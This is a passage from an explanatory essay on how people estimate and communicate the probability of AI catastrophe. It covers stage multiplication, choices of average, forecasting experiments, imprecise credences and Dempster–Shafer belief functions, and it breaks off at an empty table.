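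Multiplying six probabilities of 50% would now be a mistake, because each step that happens should raise Nora's probability for later steps. If the first step happens, she should become 90% confident that she is in the dangerous case. Her probability for the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Her probabilities for the remaining four steps are 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%. Multiplying all six, including the 50% for the first step, gives 27%. The multiple-stage fallacy is forgetting to make these updates, which here would give 1.6%.

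Real steps probably fall between these two cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave each of Carlsmith's six steps at least 65%, which suggests that a general view of AI affected all their answers. But Thorstad gave the first step 75% and the third 0.1%, so people who give one step a high probability don't always do the same for the others.

### "Dissolving AI Risk" and the choice of average

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, argues that researchers have overestimated the risk because they multiply single best guesses. Bates asked 42 people for the probabilities of steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AGI. The product of their average answers was 18.7%. When asked directly for the chance that AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe, they gave an average of 23.2%. But Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, and the essay concludes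 that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

The method, which Bates adapted from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, multiplies whole ranges of possible values. One low value is enough to make a product low, so most combinations come out low, as they did for Nora when her steps were independent. Bates acknowledges that a pessimist could describe the same result by saying that if the risk isn't low, it is probably much higher than people expect.

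The essay's 1.6% only happens to match Nora's mean. When steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, which in this survey is 18.7%. If people who worry about one step also worry about the others, it is higher still. A figure as low as 1.6% therefore has to be a different kind of average, such as a median or a geometric mean. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.3.)

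The ordinary mean is the right average to use for decisions. If the inhabitants of 64,000 planets were all in Nora's position, and the steps were independent, about 1,000 planets would face a 53% risk, and 531 of those would be lost. Another 6,000 would face a 5.9% risk, and 354 of those would be lost. Across all 64,000, about 1,000 planets would be lost, or 1.6%. Someone who relied on the median, 0.07%, would expect to lose only 47. The geometric mean of Nora's possible totals is also 0.07%, and it would be the same if one fact determined all six steps, although the expected losses would then be 17 times as high.

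Bates has good reason to care about more than the mean. A research funder who learns that the risk is probably tiny but might be above 50% should pay to find out which is true. In Nora's case, discovering that just one step had a probability of 0.1 would rule out the worst total. But this supports publishing the whole range, not using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe.

The choice is harder when the numbers come from people who disagree. If Soares's "more than 77%" counts as 77% and an anonymous reviewer's "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%, the estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers have a mean of 17%, a median of about 3% and a geometric mean of 1%. Leaving out Soares's estimate would lower the mean to 11%. Leaving out Thorstad's would hardly change the mean but raise the geometric mean to 2.7%.

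Defenders of geometric averaging can argue that the ordinary mean barely distinguishes a sceptic who says 1% from one who says one in a million, though their opinions are very different. Critics can reply that one absurdly low estimate can lower the geometric mean almost without limit, and that a single zero makes it zero. Belief functions offer another way to pool experts' estimates. A pooled figure means little unless the method is named, since the choice of method here changes the answer by a factor of 17.

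### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student, put his p(doom) at 3.38% in an article. Fourteen months later he raised it fivefold in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). Both figures start from eleven reasons for doubting doom listed by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. Robins gave probabilities to most of them and combined these into what he calls his "inside view", his estimate before taking other people's opinions into account.

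The 2026 inside view adds together the probabilities of two routes to doom. For the larger one, he gives 95% to AGI arriving by 2040, 99% to AI going far beyond human intelligence and 99% to it being a physical threat. He then gives 85% to intelligence not making it moral, 75% to it trying to conquer the universe and 80% to attempts to align it with human wishes failing. He gives 70% to people failing to stop it and 99% to it not sparing them. These multiply to 32.9%. In the other route, AI does what people want or can't physically threaten them, but there is still a 20% chance that things go badly. This adds 9.3%, for a total of 42.2%.

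The table shows what changed.

| | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 85% | 95% |
| Intelligence doesn't make AI moral | 70% | 85% |
| People fail to stop a misaligned AI | 80% | 70% |
| Inside view | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Adjustment | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 60% weight on superforecasters' 0.88% |
| Published figure | 3.38% | 17.42% |

In 2025 Robins multiplied his inside-view probability by three factors, which reduced it by more than nine-tenths. He applied one because earlier predictions of doom had failed, one because superforecasters gave low estimates, and one because AI developers and officials seemed calm. He called them "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds by the same three factors would have given a probability of 5.1%.

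By 2026 he had dropped the discounts for failed predictions and calm insiders. He now thought that most past prophets of doom were a poor comparison for leading scientists, and many AI developers had begun to give public warnings. He kept a smaller discount for the superforecasters, partly because they had so badly underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. His new formula is:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

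Most of the increase comes from this change of method, as Robins himself says. His new inside view would have produced only 3.8% with the old multipliers, and his old inside view would have produced 15.5% with the new formula.

He had already changed this adjustment in a July 2025 debate with Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, where he weakened all three discounts during the conversation, raising his estimate from 3% to 8%. He said his 95% error bars would run from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%. Shapira warned that his own list was too rough to justify multiplying the items as if they were independent.

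The formula also averages the probabilities of two different events. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Robins's inside-view estimate is for any future he would call doom.

The second decimal place helps a reader check Robins's arithmetic, but it adds no information about the risk. He calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary", and each percentage point of it moves the answer by 0.41 points. The last digit could be informative only if he knew the right weight to within about a fortieth of a percentage point. A weight of 50% would give 21.6%, and a weight of 70% would give 13.3%. He also mentions that he could have combined the two estimates logarithmically. A geometric average of the odds with the same 60% weight would have given a p(doom) of about 5%.

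## How a number gains authority

A reader who learns that Robins's p(doom) is 17.42% might easily think he had measured something, since people rarely use two decimal places for a hunch. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that people trust a claim about risk more when it comes with a number, even if the number is a guess, because most probabilities they come across have a sound method behind them, such as the use of an insurer's records.

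Such a number could mislead the person who reads it, the person who has to produce it, or a public that hears it third-hand. US intelligence analysts often avoid numbers for this reason. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, they explained that exact ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reported what they believed were the first direct tests of this worry. They ran two experiments with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

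### Readers

If numbers make guesses seem more authoritative than they are, readers might support risky actions more readily, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or see less need to wait for more information. Friedman and colleagues tested all three possibilities with fictional stories about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some participants saw every probability in words and others saw percentages.

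In one version of the hostage story, analysts think it "likely" (65%) that three American aid workers are in a compound in Syria. If they are, special forces are "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. There is an "even chance" (50%) that soldiers will be hurt, and it is "unlikely" (35%) that civilians will be. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting. The table shows how much lower support was among people who saw numbers. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the format had no effect.

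| Participants | Stories | Change in support | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, National War College | all | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| Officials, National War College | hostage, middling odds | −0.92 | 0.03 |
| Officials, Air University | hostage, middling odds | −0.81 | under 0.001 |
| Online | all | −0.45 | under 0.001 |
| Online | hostage, middling odds | −0.98 | under 0.001 |

Across all the stories, numbers made little difference to the War College officials' willingness to act, and they made online participants more cautious. Support fell most when the odds were middling and didn't rise when the odds were good, so numbers did not strengthen reactions in both directions. Readers who saw numbers were also more willing to wait. Among the Air University officials, who read only the hostage story, support for gathering more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

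Some of this caution may have come from how the researchers converted words into numbers. They used the midpoint of each phrase's range on an evenly divided scale, which turned "unlikely" into 35%. But an earlier review that they cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" about 69% and "very likely" about 85%. Readers who understood the words that way would have put the chance of a successful rescue at 59% (0.69 × 0.85) and the risk to civilians at 16%. Readers given the numbers faced worse odds, with a 52% chance of success (0.65 × 0.80) and a 35% risk to civilians. This difference could have hidden a small effect of the kind that critics fear.

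The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that a percentage pushes people into rash action, but it is weaker evidence about p(doom). Participants in both groups read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning people often omit when they repeat Hinton's 10–20%. The researchers also measured what participants wanted to do, not how much evidence they thought lay behind the estimates. The cautious choice was also obvious, since the raid could be postponed. With AI, some people think it reckless to keep building more powerful systems, while others think it reckless to give up their benefits or let a rival country build them first, so knowing that numbers make people cautious isn't enough to predict which side they would take.

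Numbers may have a different effect when only some considerations are quantified. *Does counting change what counts?* (2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made choices such as which of two candidates to hire. According to Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, people tended to favour whichever option did better on the features given as numbers. This is consistent with the hostage result, because every probability in that story took the same form.

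People arguing about AI often put a percentage on extinction, but rarely on harms such as a gradual loss of political freedom. If the hiring result carries over, p(doom) could draw attention away from those harms even if nobody thinks it rests on strong evidence. The same effect could work against people who worry about extinction if they argue only in words while their opponents put a dollar figure on the cost of slowing AI down.

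### The people who give the numbers

In the second experiment, people estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be dead or living abroad within six months. Some answered in percentages, and others chose one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues thought that answering in numbers might make people less accurate, and that it might make them hedge, for fear of looking wrong, or make them too sure.

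Giving estimates as numbers made people overconfident. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50% (for example, 76% or 24%), while their phrases were 19 points away. The gap between numbers and phrases was the same size among online participants. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and online participants who used numbers had scores 11% worse. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the extra confidence.

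Their suggested reason is that someone who is very sure may start at 100% and come down a little, to 95%. Someone choosing a phrase to express the same slight doubt may settle on "very likely", which in official US usage can mean as little as 80%.

This is consistent with the finding that rounding made the Good Judgment Project's forecasts less accurate, because here the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven groups as the phrases before scoring them, which removed any benefit from finer distinctions. The size of the effect depends on how one reads the phrases. A participant who chose "remote" may have meant 3%, but the main method treated it as covering everything up to 14%. Two other methods reduced the gap to between 4% and 8%.

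The least accurate people accounted for most of the gap. Leaving out the worst quarter reduced it to 5% among officials and 3% among online participants. There was no significant gap among people who scored better than the median.

A tendency to move too far from 50% would make low estimates too low as well as high ones too high. It would cast doubt on Andreessen's 0% as much as on Yampolskiy's 99.99%, so the experiment gives no reason to think the published p(doom) figures are too high overall. Superforecasters may avoid this error altogether, judging by the better half of the participants. But most of the experiment's questions had answers that somebody could look up, and people who answer such questions well may still be too sure about extinction.

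### Why experts give a single number

Some experts state exact figures because other people reward them for it. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Manski (2018) calls it "incredible certitude" (literally, certitude that isn't credible) to report an exact prediction or estimate that the data and believable assumptions can't support. In 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office reported that a health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, without giving a margin of error. Journalists mostly repeated this as fact. Yet the economist Alan Auerbach had written of similar tax estimates that one could often honestly report a figure twice or half as large.

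Manski describes several incentives to understate uncertainty. Government statisticians may fear that Congress will cut their funding if they admit doubts. Consultants believe clients want one number. He repeats a story about an economist who offered President Lyndon Johnson a likely range for some quantity and was told, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Scientists reward their colleagues for strong, novel findings, and an impatient public rewards simple analyses that make a clear recommendation.

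He admits that most of his evidence for these incentives is remarks and anecdotes like this one. He looks more closely at the excuse that people can't cope with uncertainty, and finds little support for it in psychology. Clinical intolerance of uncertainty affects at most about 7% of people at some point in their lives, though people can dislike a range without having a disorder. But experts may also overestimate how much giving a range would damage their credibility. *When unlikely outcomes occur* reports that when an event happened despite a forecast that it was improbable, forecasters lost less credibility if they had given a number than if they had said "unlikely". A range protected their credibility as well as a single figure did.

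A p(doom) of 10% expresses uncertainty about what will happen, so it isn't incredible certitude in the way that the $138 billion was. Manski himself treats acting on a subjective probability as a standard way to decide under uncertainty. The fault appears when somebody presents 10% as though the evidence had ruled out 1% and 40%. Carlsmith avoided it by publishing a range of about 1% to 40% alongside his 5%, and Hinton by calling his numbers gut feelings. A journalist who prints the figure without the qualification reintroduces the fault. Manski calls exaggerated public reporting of this kind "media overreach". His term for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions, "dueling certitudes", fits Yampolskiy and Andreessen well.

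### From unease to a percentage and back

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. If so, stating the fears as percentages only makes them look like the result of a method.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In a November 2023 episode of a New York Times podcast, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*, Khan put her p(doom) at 15% and described this as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the remark bewildered experts, and that 15% is about a thousand times more than they could comfortably call optimistic. If doom means that everyone dies, a 15% chance amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. They think that most people lack the training to weigh very small or very large numbers, and instead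 sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small".

Khan may have been comparing herself with people who gave higher figures. If so, listeners could tell from the 15% where she stood in an argument, and "optimistic" was a fair description. But listeners could notice the problem only because she gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, Narayanan and Kapoor might have assumed she agreed with them.

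A similar misunderstanding reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger backed him publicly and gave his figure of over 10%. Many people took this for a blunder or marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

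If the speaker means the number, the outsiders are right about the danger. A credence of 10% with very low resilience is still 10% for anyone who has to decide today, and it warrants as much alarm as any other 10% chance of the same disaster. The outsiders are wrong if they assume Hubinger has anything like Boeing's test data. A speaker who means only "I have no idea" should say so, because 10% tells listeners that survival is much more likely than extinction. Hubinger doesn't seem to have meant only that, since he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

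Narayanan and Kapoor would drop the numbers. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, though they praise its bluntness. The statement avoids false precision by giving no probability. But someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign it, so readers can't tell from a signature how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

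### Numbers as signs of membership

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that claiming a high p(doom) "seems to have become a way to signal one's identity" and commitment within the AI safety community. They offer no data for this, but they point to research led by Shazeda Ahmed that describes the community as close-knit. Close ties would make signalling more likely, but they don't show that anyone states a number they don't believe.

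People who work on AI safety could give high probabilities without signalling group membership, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take up the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point about selection. A low probability can signal membership too, since a technology investor has as much reason to sound confident as a safety researcher has to sound worried.

The existing evidence for signalling is indirect. The most worried people in the 2022 tournament gave especially extreme forecasts only where events couldn't soon prove them wrong. Signalling would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the danger will come late. Khan openly tied her number to a camp. Hinton lowered his public figure to allow for other people's opinions, but that moved him towards the middle, and giving weight to colleagues who disagree is often good reasoning. A better test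 would be to ask the same people for one figure in public and another in private, and see whether the public figures were closer to those of their own group.

### What "a fair chance" concealed

Defenders of numbers reply that words are worse, because they hide disagreement and nobody can score them for accuracy. Their favourite example is the Bay of Pigs memorandum of 3 February 1961, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed a 30% chance as "a fair chance of ultimate success" and left President Kennedy thinking that the odds were good. Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the memorandum, expected readers to take this as "not too good", according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) reports that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled understanding that the plan would probably fail, while David Shoup, the head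 of the Marine Corps, thought that it should have worked. Friedman also reports that supporters of the invasion kept quoting the phrase in its favour.

People still disagree about what "fair chance" means. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop took it to mean anything from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, twice what the chiefs had in mind.

Gray gave the figure of three in ten in an interview about fifteen years after the Bay of Pigs invasion, when he knew that it had failed and regretted not having insisted on numbers. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were assessing an earlier plan to land near the port of Trinidad, so their 30% would not have applied to the landing that Kennedy approved. The chiefs were also favourable about initial military success but thought that ultimate success would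 need a large popular uprising or more troops. Kennedy would have needed a number for each kind of success, and one for the new plan as well.

Still, numbers communicate a judgement more reliably than words do. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers came closer to the intended probability when they saw a number, alone or beside a phrase, than when they saw only a phrase.

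Numbers also make it harder to escape blame. An official who wrote "a fair chance" can call it a warning after a failure or an endorsement after a success, but one who wrote 30% can't do both. With AI, this advantage mostly applies to forecasts of events that people would survive, because someone has to be alive to check the forecast.

Numerical probabilities can expose a disagreement without resolving it. In April 2011 President Obama asked for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Friedman reports answers of 95% from the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit, 60% from the agency's deputy director, and as low as 30% or 40% from teams whose job was to be sceptical. Obama later said the percentages had "disguised uncertainty". But if everyone except the sceptics had said "probably", he would not have known how much his advisers disagreed. He lacked an account of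 why they differed and whether anything they could still find out would bring their estimates closer together.

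## Ranges, sets of probabilities and belief functions

A single percentage, such as Maria's 50% for both the coin and the wrestler, doesn't show whether the person giving it has strong evidence or hardly any. Forecasters can also state its resilience, but some philosophers and risk analysts would replace the single number.

### Ellsberg's urn

The classic argument against a single number comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before one ball is drawn at random, people choose between tickets 1 and 2, then between tickets 3 and 4.

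| Ticket | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People often choose tickets 1 and 4, the two with known chances. No single probability assignment fits both choices. Someone who picks ticket 1 for its better chance of winning must think red more likely than black, but picking ticket 4 for the same reason means thinking "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore black more likely than red.

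These choices break one of the rules behind Savage's 1954 proof that a consistent person acts on a single probability for each event. Under that rule, people should ignore any outcome in which both options pay the same. A yellow ball pays nothing on tickets 1 and 2 and $100 on tickets 3 and 4, so somebody who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4. Ellsberg reports that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he pointed this out.

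Ellsberg called the missing factor "ambiguity", which depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and whether the sources agree. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. Ellsberg thought that many people in ambiguous situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

His evidence came from asking people what they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that later experiments have often found the same pattern, though some suggest it is less common than people assume. The entry adds that people may avoid ticket 2 because they suspect the urn is rigged, since in ordinary life strangers who offer bets usually know something the other person doesn't.

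Ellsberg's urn poses a problem for Ramsey's way of measuring credences. Priya valued a ticket on a Mars landing as highly as a draw from an urn with 40 red balls in 100, which seemed to show a credence of 40%. But if she dislikes ambiguity, she might value a ticket on *no* landing only as highly as a draw from an urn with 50 red balls. The two figures add up to 90%. No bookmaker could exploit this, because she would pay at most 40 and 50 cents for tickets that pay a dollar if they win, and would sell them for no less than 50 and 60 cents. Her credence in a landing is better described as a range from 40% to 50%.

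### Imprecise credences

An imprecise credence is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function assigns coherent probabilities to all the claims the person has considered. The set is often compared to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The person believes only what all the members agree on.

For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3. One gives black 0 and yellow 2/3, another gives them 1/3 each, and so on. The committee's ranges for black and yellow are therefore both 0 to 2/3. But the ranges alone don't show that every member's probabilities for black and yellow add up to 2/3, so philosophers prefer to work with the whole set.

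The philosopher James Joyce argues that people should sometimes have imprecise credences because a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it. If a coin has landed heads in about half of many tosses, the evidence supports a credence of 50% in heads. If somebody knows only that a coin may be biased, by any amount in either direction, Joyce thinks their credence in heads should be the whole range from 0 to 100%. If they said 50%, they would be claiming knowledge they don't have. Another philosopher, Mark Kaplan, calls the demand for an exact number in such cases "the sin of false precision".

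*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) illustrates the view that sparse evidence can call for a range of probabilities, before arguing against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Being smarter or having a faster computer wouldn't help, because there is so little evidence to work with.

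A small change to a bet can show whether somebody has an exact credence. Suppose Hana can choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if an AI system seriously escapes human control by 2035, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn with 28 red balls in 100. If her credence in an escape is exactly 28%, she is indifferent, and a 29th red ball should make her choose the urn. If her credence runs from 5% to 60%, one more red ball won't help her decide.

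Ranges can also arise from exact numbers. Nora's six steps each had a 50% probability, and the probability of all six came to 1.6% or 27%, depending on how the steps were related. If she knows nothing about how they are related, she can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 50%. To give a single figure, she would have to make an assumption about that relationship.

But the width of a range doesn't reliably show how much evidence somebody has. Two trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range, even though they provided plenty of evidence.

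### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody has explained how a person with a range should act. He imagines someone, here called Sally, who cares only about money and whose credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The table shows their expected values.

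| Credence in rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Anybody with a single credence would accept at least one bet, because A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and B at any credence above 40%. But some members of Sally's committee oppose A and others oppose B. If she may refuse any bet that some members oppose, she may refuse both and so give up a certain $5.

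Elga considers several responses and rejects them all. Sally could always act on the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then her evidence would determine exact betting odds, which is what defenders of ranges wanted to avoid. She could narrow her credence to 60–80% after refusing A, which would make B attractive, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about the weather. Or she could have a rule against refusing B after refusing A. Elga replies that B offers her the same money whether or not she was offered A, so her earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

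Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, argues that people's mixed intuitions about such sequences are evidence for imprecise credences. Elga has acknowledged, in a correction to his paper, that one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule gives odd advice in other cases.

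Elga's example shows the danger of deciding one bet at a time. If Sally compared taking both bets with taking neither, taking both would have the higher expected value on every probability in her range. But even if there were no good rule for acting on a range, it wouldn't follow that her evidence supported a 45% chance of rain better than a 40% chance.

### When learning widens the range

Evidence can widen a set of probabilities, even though people expect it to make their beliefs more definite. This is called dilation, and the philosopher Roger White has a puzzle that makes it look absurd.

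Tom has no idea whether a village has more than 500 residents, so his credence runs from 0 to 100%. A friend who knows the answer writes the true statement ("more than 500" or "500 or fewer") on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. The friend then paints over the coin's original markings so that Tom can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, Tom is exactly 50% confident that the coin will land heads.

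The coin lands with "more than 500" showing, so it has landed heads if the village has more than 500 residents and tails if it doesn't. Tom's credence in heads must now match his credence about the village, which runs from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if "500 or fewer" had landed face up, so Tom knew before the toss that he would end up with the widest possible range. White asks why Tom shouldn't have adopted that range before the toss, although doing so seems silly for a fair coin.

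Defenders reply that each committee member behaves sensibly. A member who is 90% confident that the village has more than 500 residents will move to 90% for heads if "more than 500" shows and to 10% if "500 or fewer" does. The two results are equally likely, so the member's probabilities for heads average 50%. The committee's range would be the same after either result, but members at the high end after one result would be at the low end after the other.

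That answers the charge of incoherence, but dilation still has a drawback. Someone with a single credence never expects free information to make their decisions worse. Tom would take a bet on heads at slightly better than even odds before looking at the coin, but he might refuse it afterwards, so he might prefer not to look.

It is easier to accept that new evidence can widen a range of probabilities when nobody knows whether the evidence makes catastrophe more or less likely. Ana and Ben interpreted an AI system's discovery of thousands of security flaws in opposite ways. If both sat on a committee, its range for the probability of catastrophe would have widened from 9–72% to 5–76%. Someone who found both interpretations reasonable should be less sure what to think after the discovery than before.

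### Exact endpoints and how to grade them

If the evidence about AI is too thin to support a probability of exactly 10%, it also seems too thin to support a range of exactly 1–40%, since both endpoints would be arbitrary too. Giving each endpoint its own range repeats the problem. Giving each possible probability a weight lets someone average them into a single number again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that any model of belief simplifies, and that a set of probabilities needs only enough detail for the job, just as somebody calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon's gravity. This is reasonable if the endpoints make little difference, but sometimes they matter a great deal. The table shows how three ranges change after five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false.

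| Range before | Range after |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.01% to 99.99% | 2.4% to almost 100% |
| 1% to 99% | 71% to almost 100% |

Someone who starts with the widest range can never learn anything, because a member at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) argues that nobody should ever have a credence that wide. Leaving out only the most extreme members doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could say on thin evidence whether the lower end of the range should be 0.01% or 1%, and that choice determines whether the lower end is 2.4% or 71% after updating. A range makes this dependence on the starting point visible but doesn't reduce it, since a single starting credence of 0.01% or 1% would be just as sensitive.

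Ranges are also hard to grade. The Brier and log scores reward people for reporting their real credence, but no scoring rule can do this for imprecise credences in general. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use this result to argue against Joyce, who defends imprecise credences and also holds that credences are rational because of how close they come to the truth. They argue that these two views can't both be right. In practice, a forecaster who says "1–40%" can't build up a record in the same way as one who says "12%".

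A range can still be easy to explain. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of an AI model producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. The evaluator thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

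Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assign separate numbers to the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using them for AI catastrophe.

Lohn starts with a die with three visible faces and three hidden ones. One of the visible faces has a star and the other two are blank. How likely is a roll to show a star?

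- The *belief* in a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has one.
- The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two faces definitely don't.
- A *probability* estimate might be 1/3, because one in three of the visible faces has a star.

Plausibility is 1 minus the belief that the claim is false. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance, which is 3/6 here because three faces are hidden. Lohn writes the assessment as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which lists the support for a star, the support against it and the ignorance.

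Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury an 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation is worthless and Mustard may still be guilty. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], for belief in guilt, belief in innocence and uncommitted belief. An ordinary 80% probability of guilt would imply a 20% probability of innocence.

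Triplets could have prevented some of the confusion over Hubinger's "over 10%". An engineer with thorough test data might give [0.1, 0.9, 0], while somebody with little evidence might give [0.01, 0.09, 0.9]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the support for the claim by the total support for and against it, which gives 10% in both cases.

### Equal belief at 0.1% and 25%

Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's project with two groups who disagreed about AI, using probabilities of catastrophe of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group. (These differ slightly from the 0.12% and 20% quoted for the same project.) The worried group's probability is 250 times the sceptics', but both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe.

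| | Support for catastrophe | Support against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these numbers, the groups agree that there is hardly any evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown.

This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups for triplets. Lohn points out that their reasons suggest instead that the worried group probably had more belief in catastrophe and the sceptics more belief against it. The worried group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent beings had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

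The example also depends heavily on Lohn's conversion formula, which leaves out ignorance. The worried group's 25% comes from comparing 0.05% with 0.15%, and increasing the first figure to 0.1% would raise the probability to 40%. The formula can fail badly even for the die. If only one face were visible and it had a star, the triplet would be [1/6, 0, 5/6] and the formula would give a star a probability of 100%. Another common method divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It would give the sceptics 25% and the worried group 50%, reducing their disagreement from a factor of 250 to a factor of two.

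### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they are sure they have all the relevant evidence, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies the numbers in pairs:

both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

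Both results come from the same two opinions, but the first makes catastrophe look unlikely and the second leaves nearly a third of the question open. The table shows how the results change if the experts admit to some ignorance. In the middle row, an analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance. In the last row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

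| What the experts know | Dempster: belief | Dempster: plausibility | Yager: belief | Yager: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
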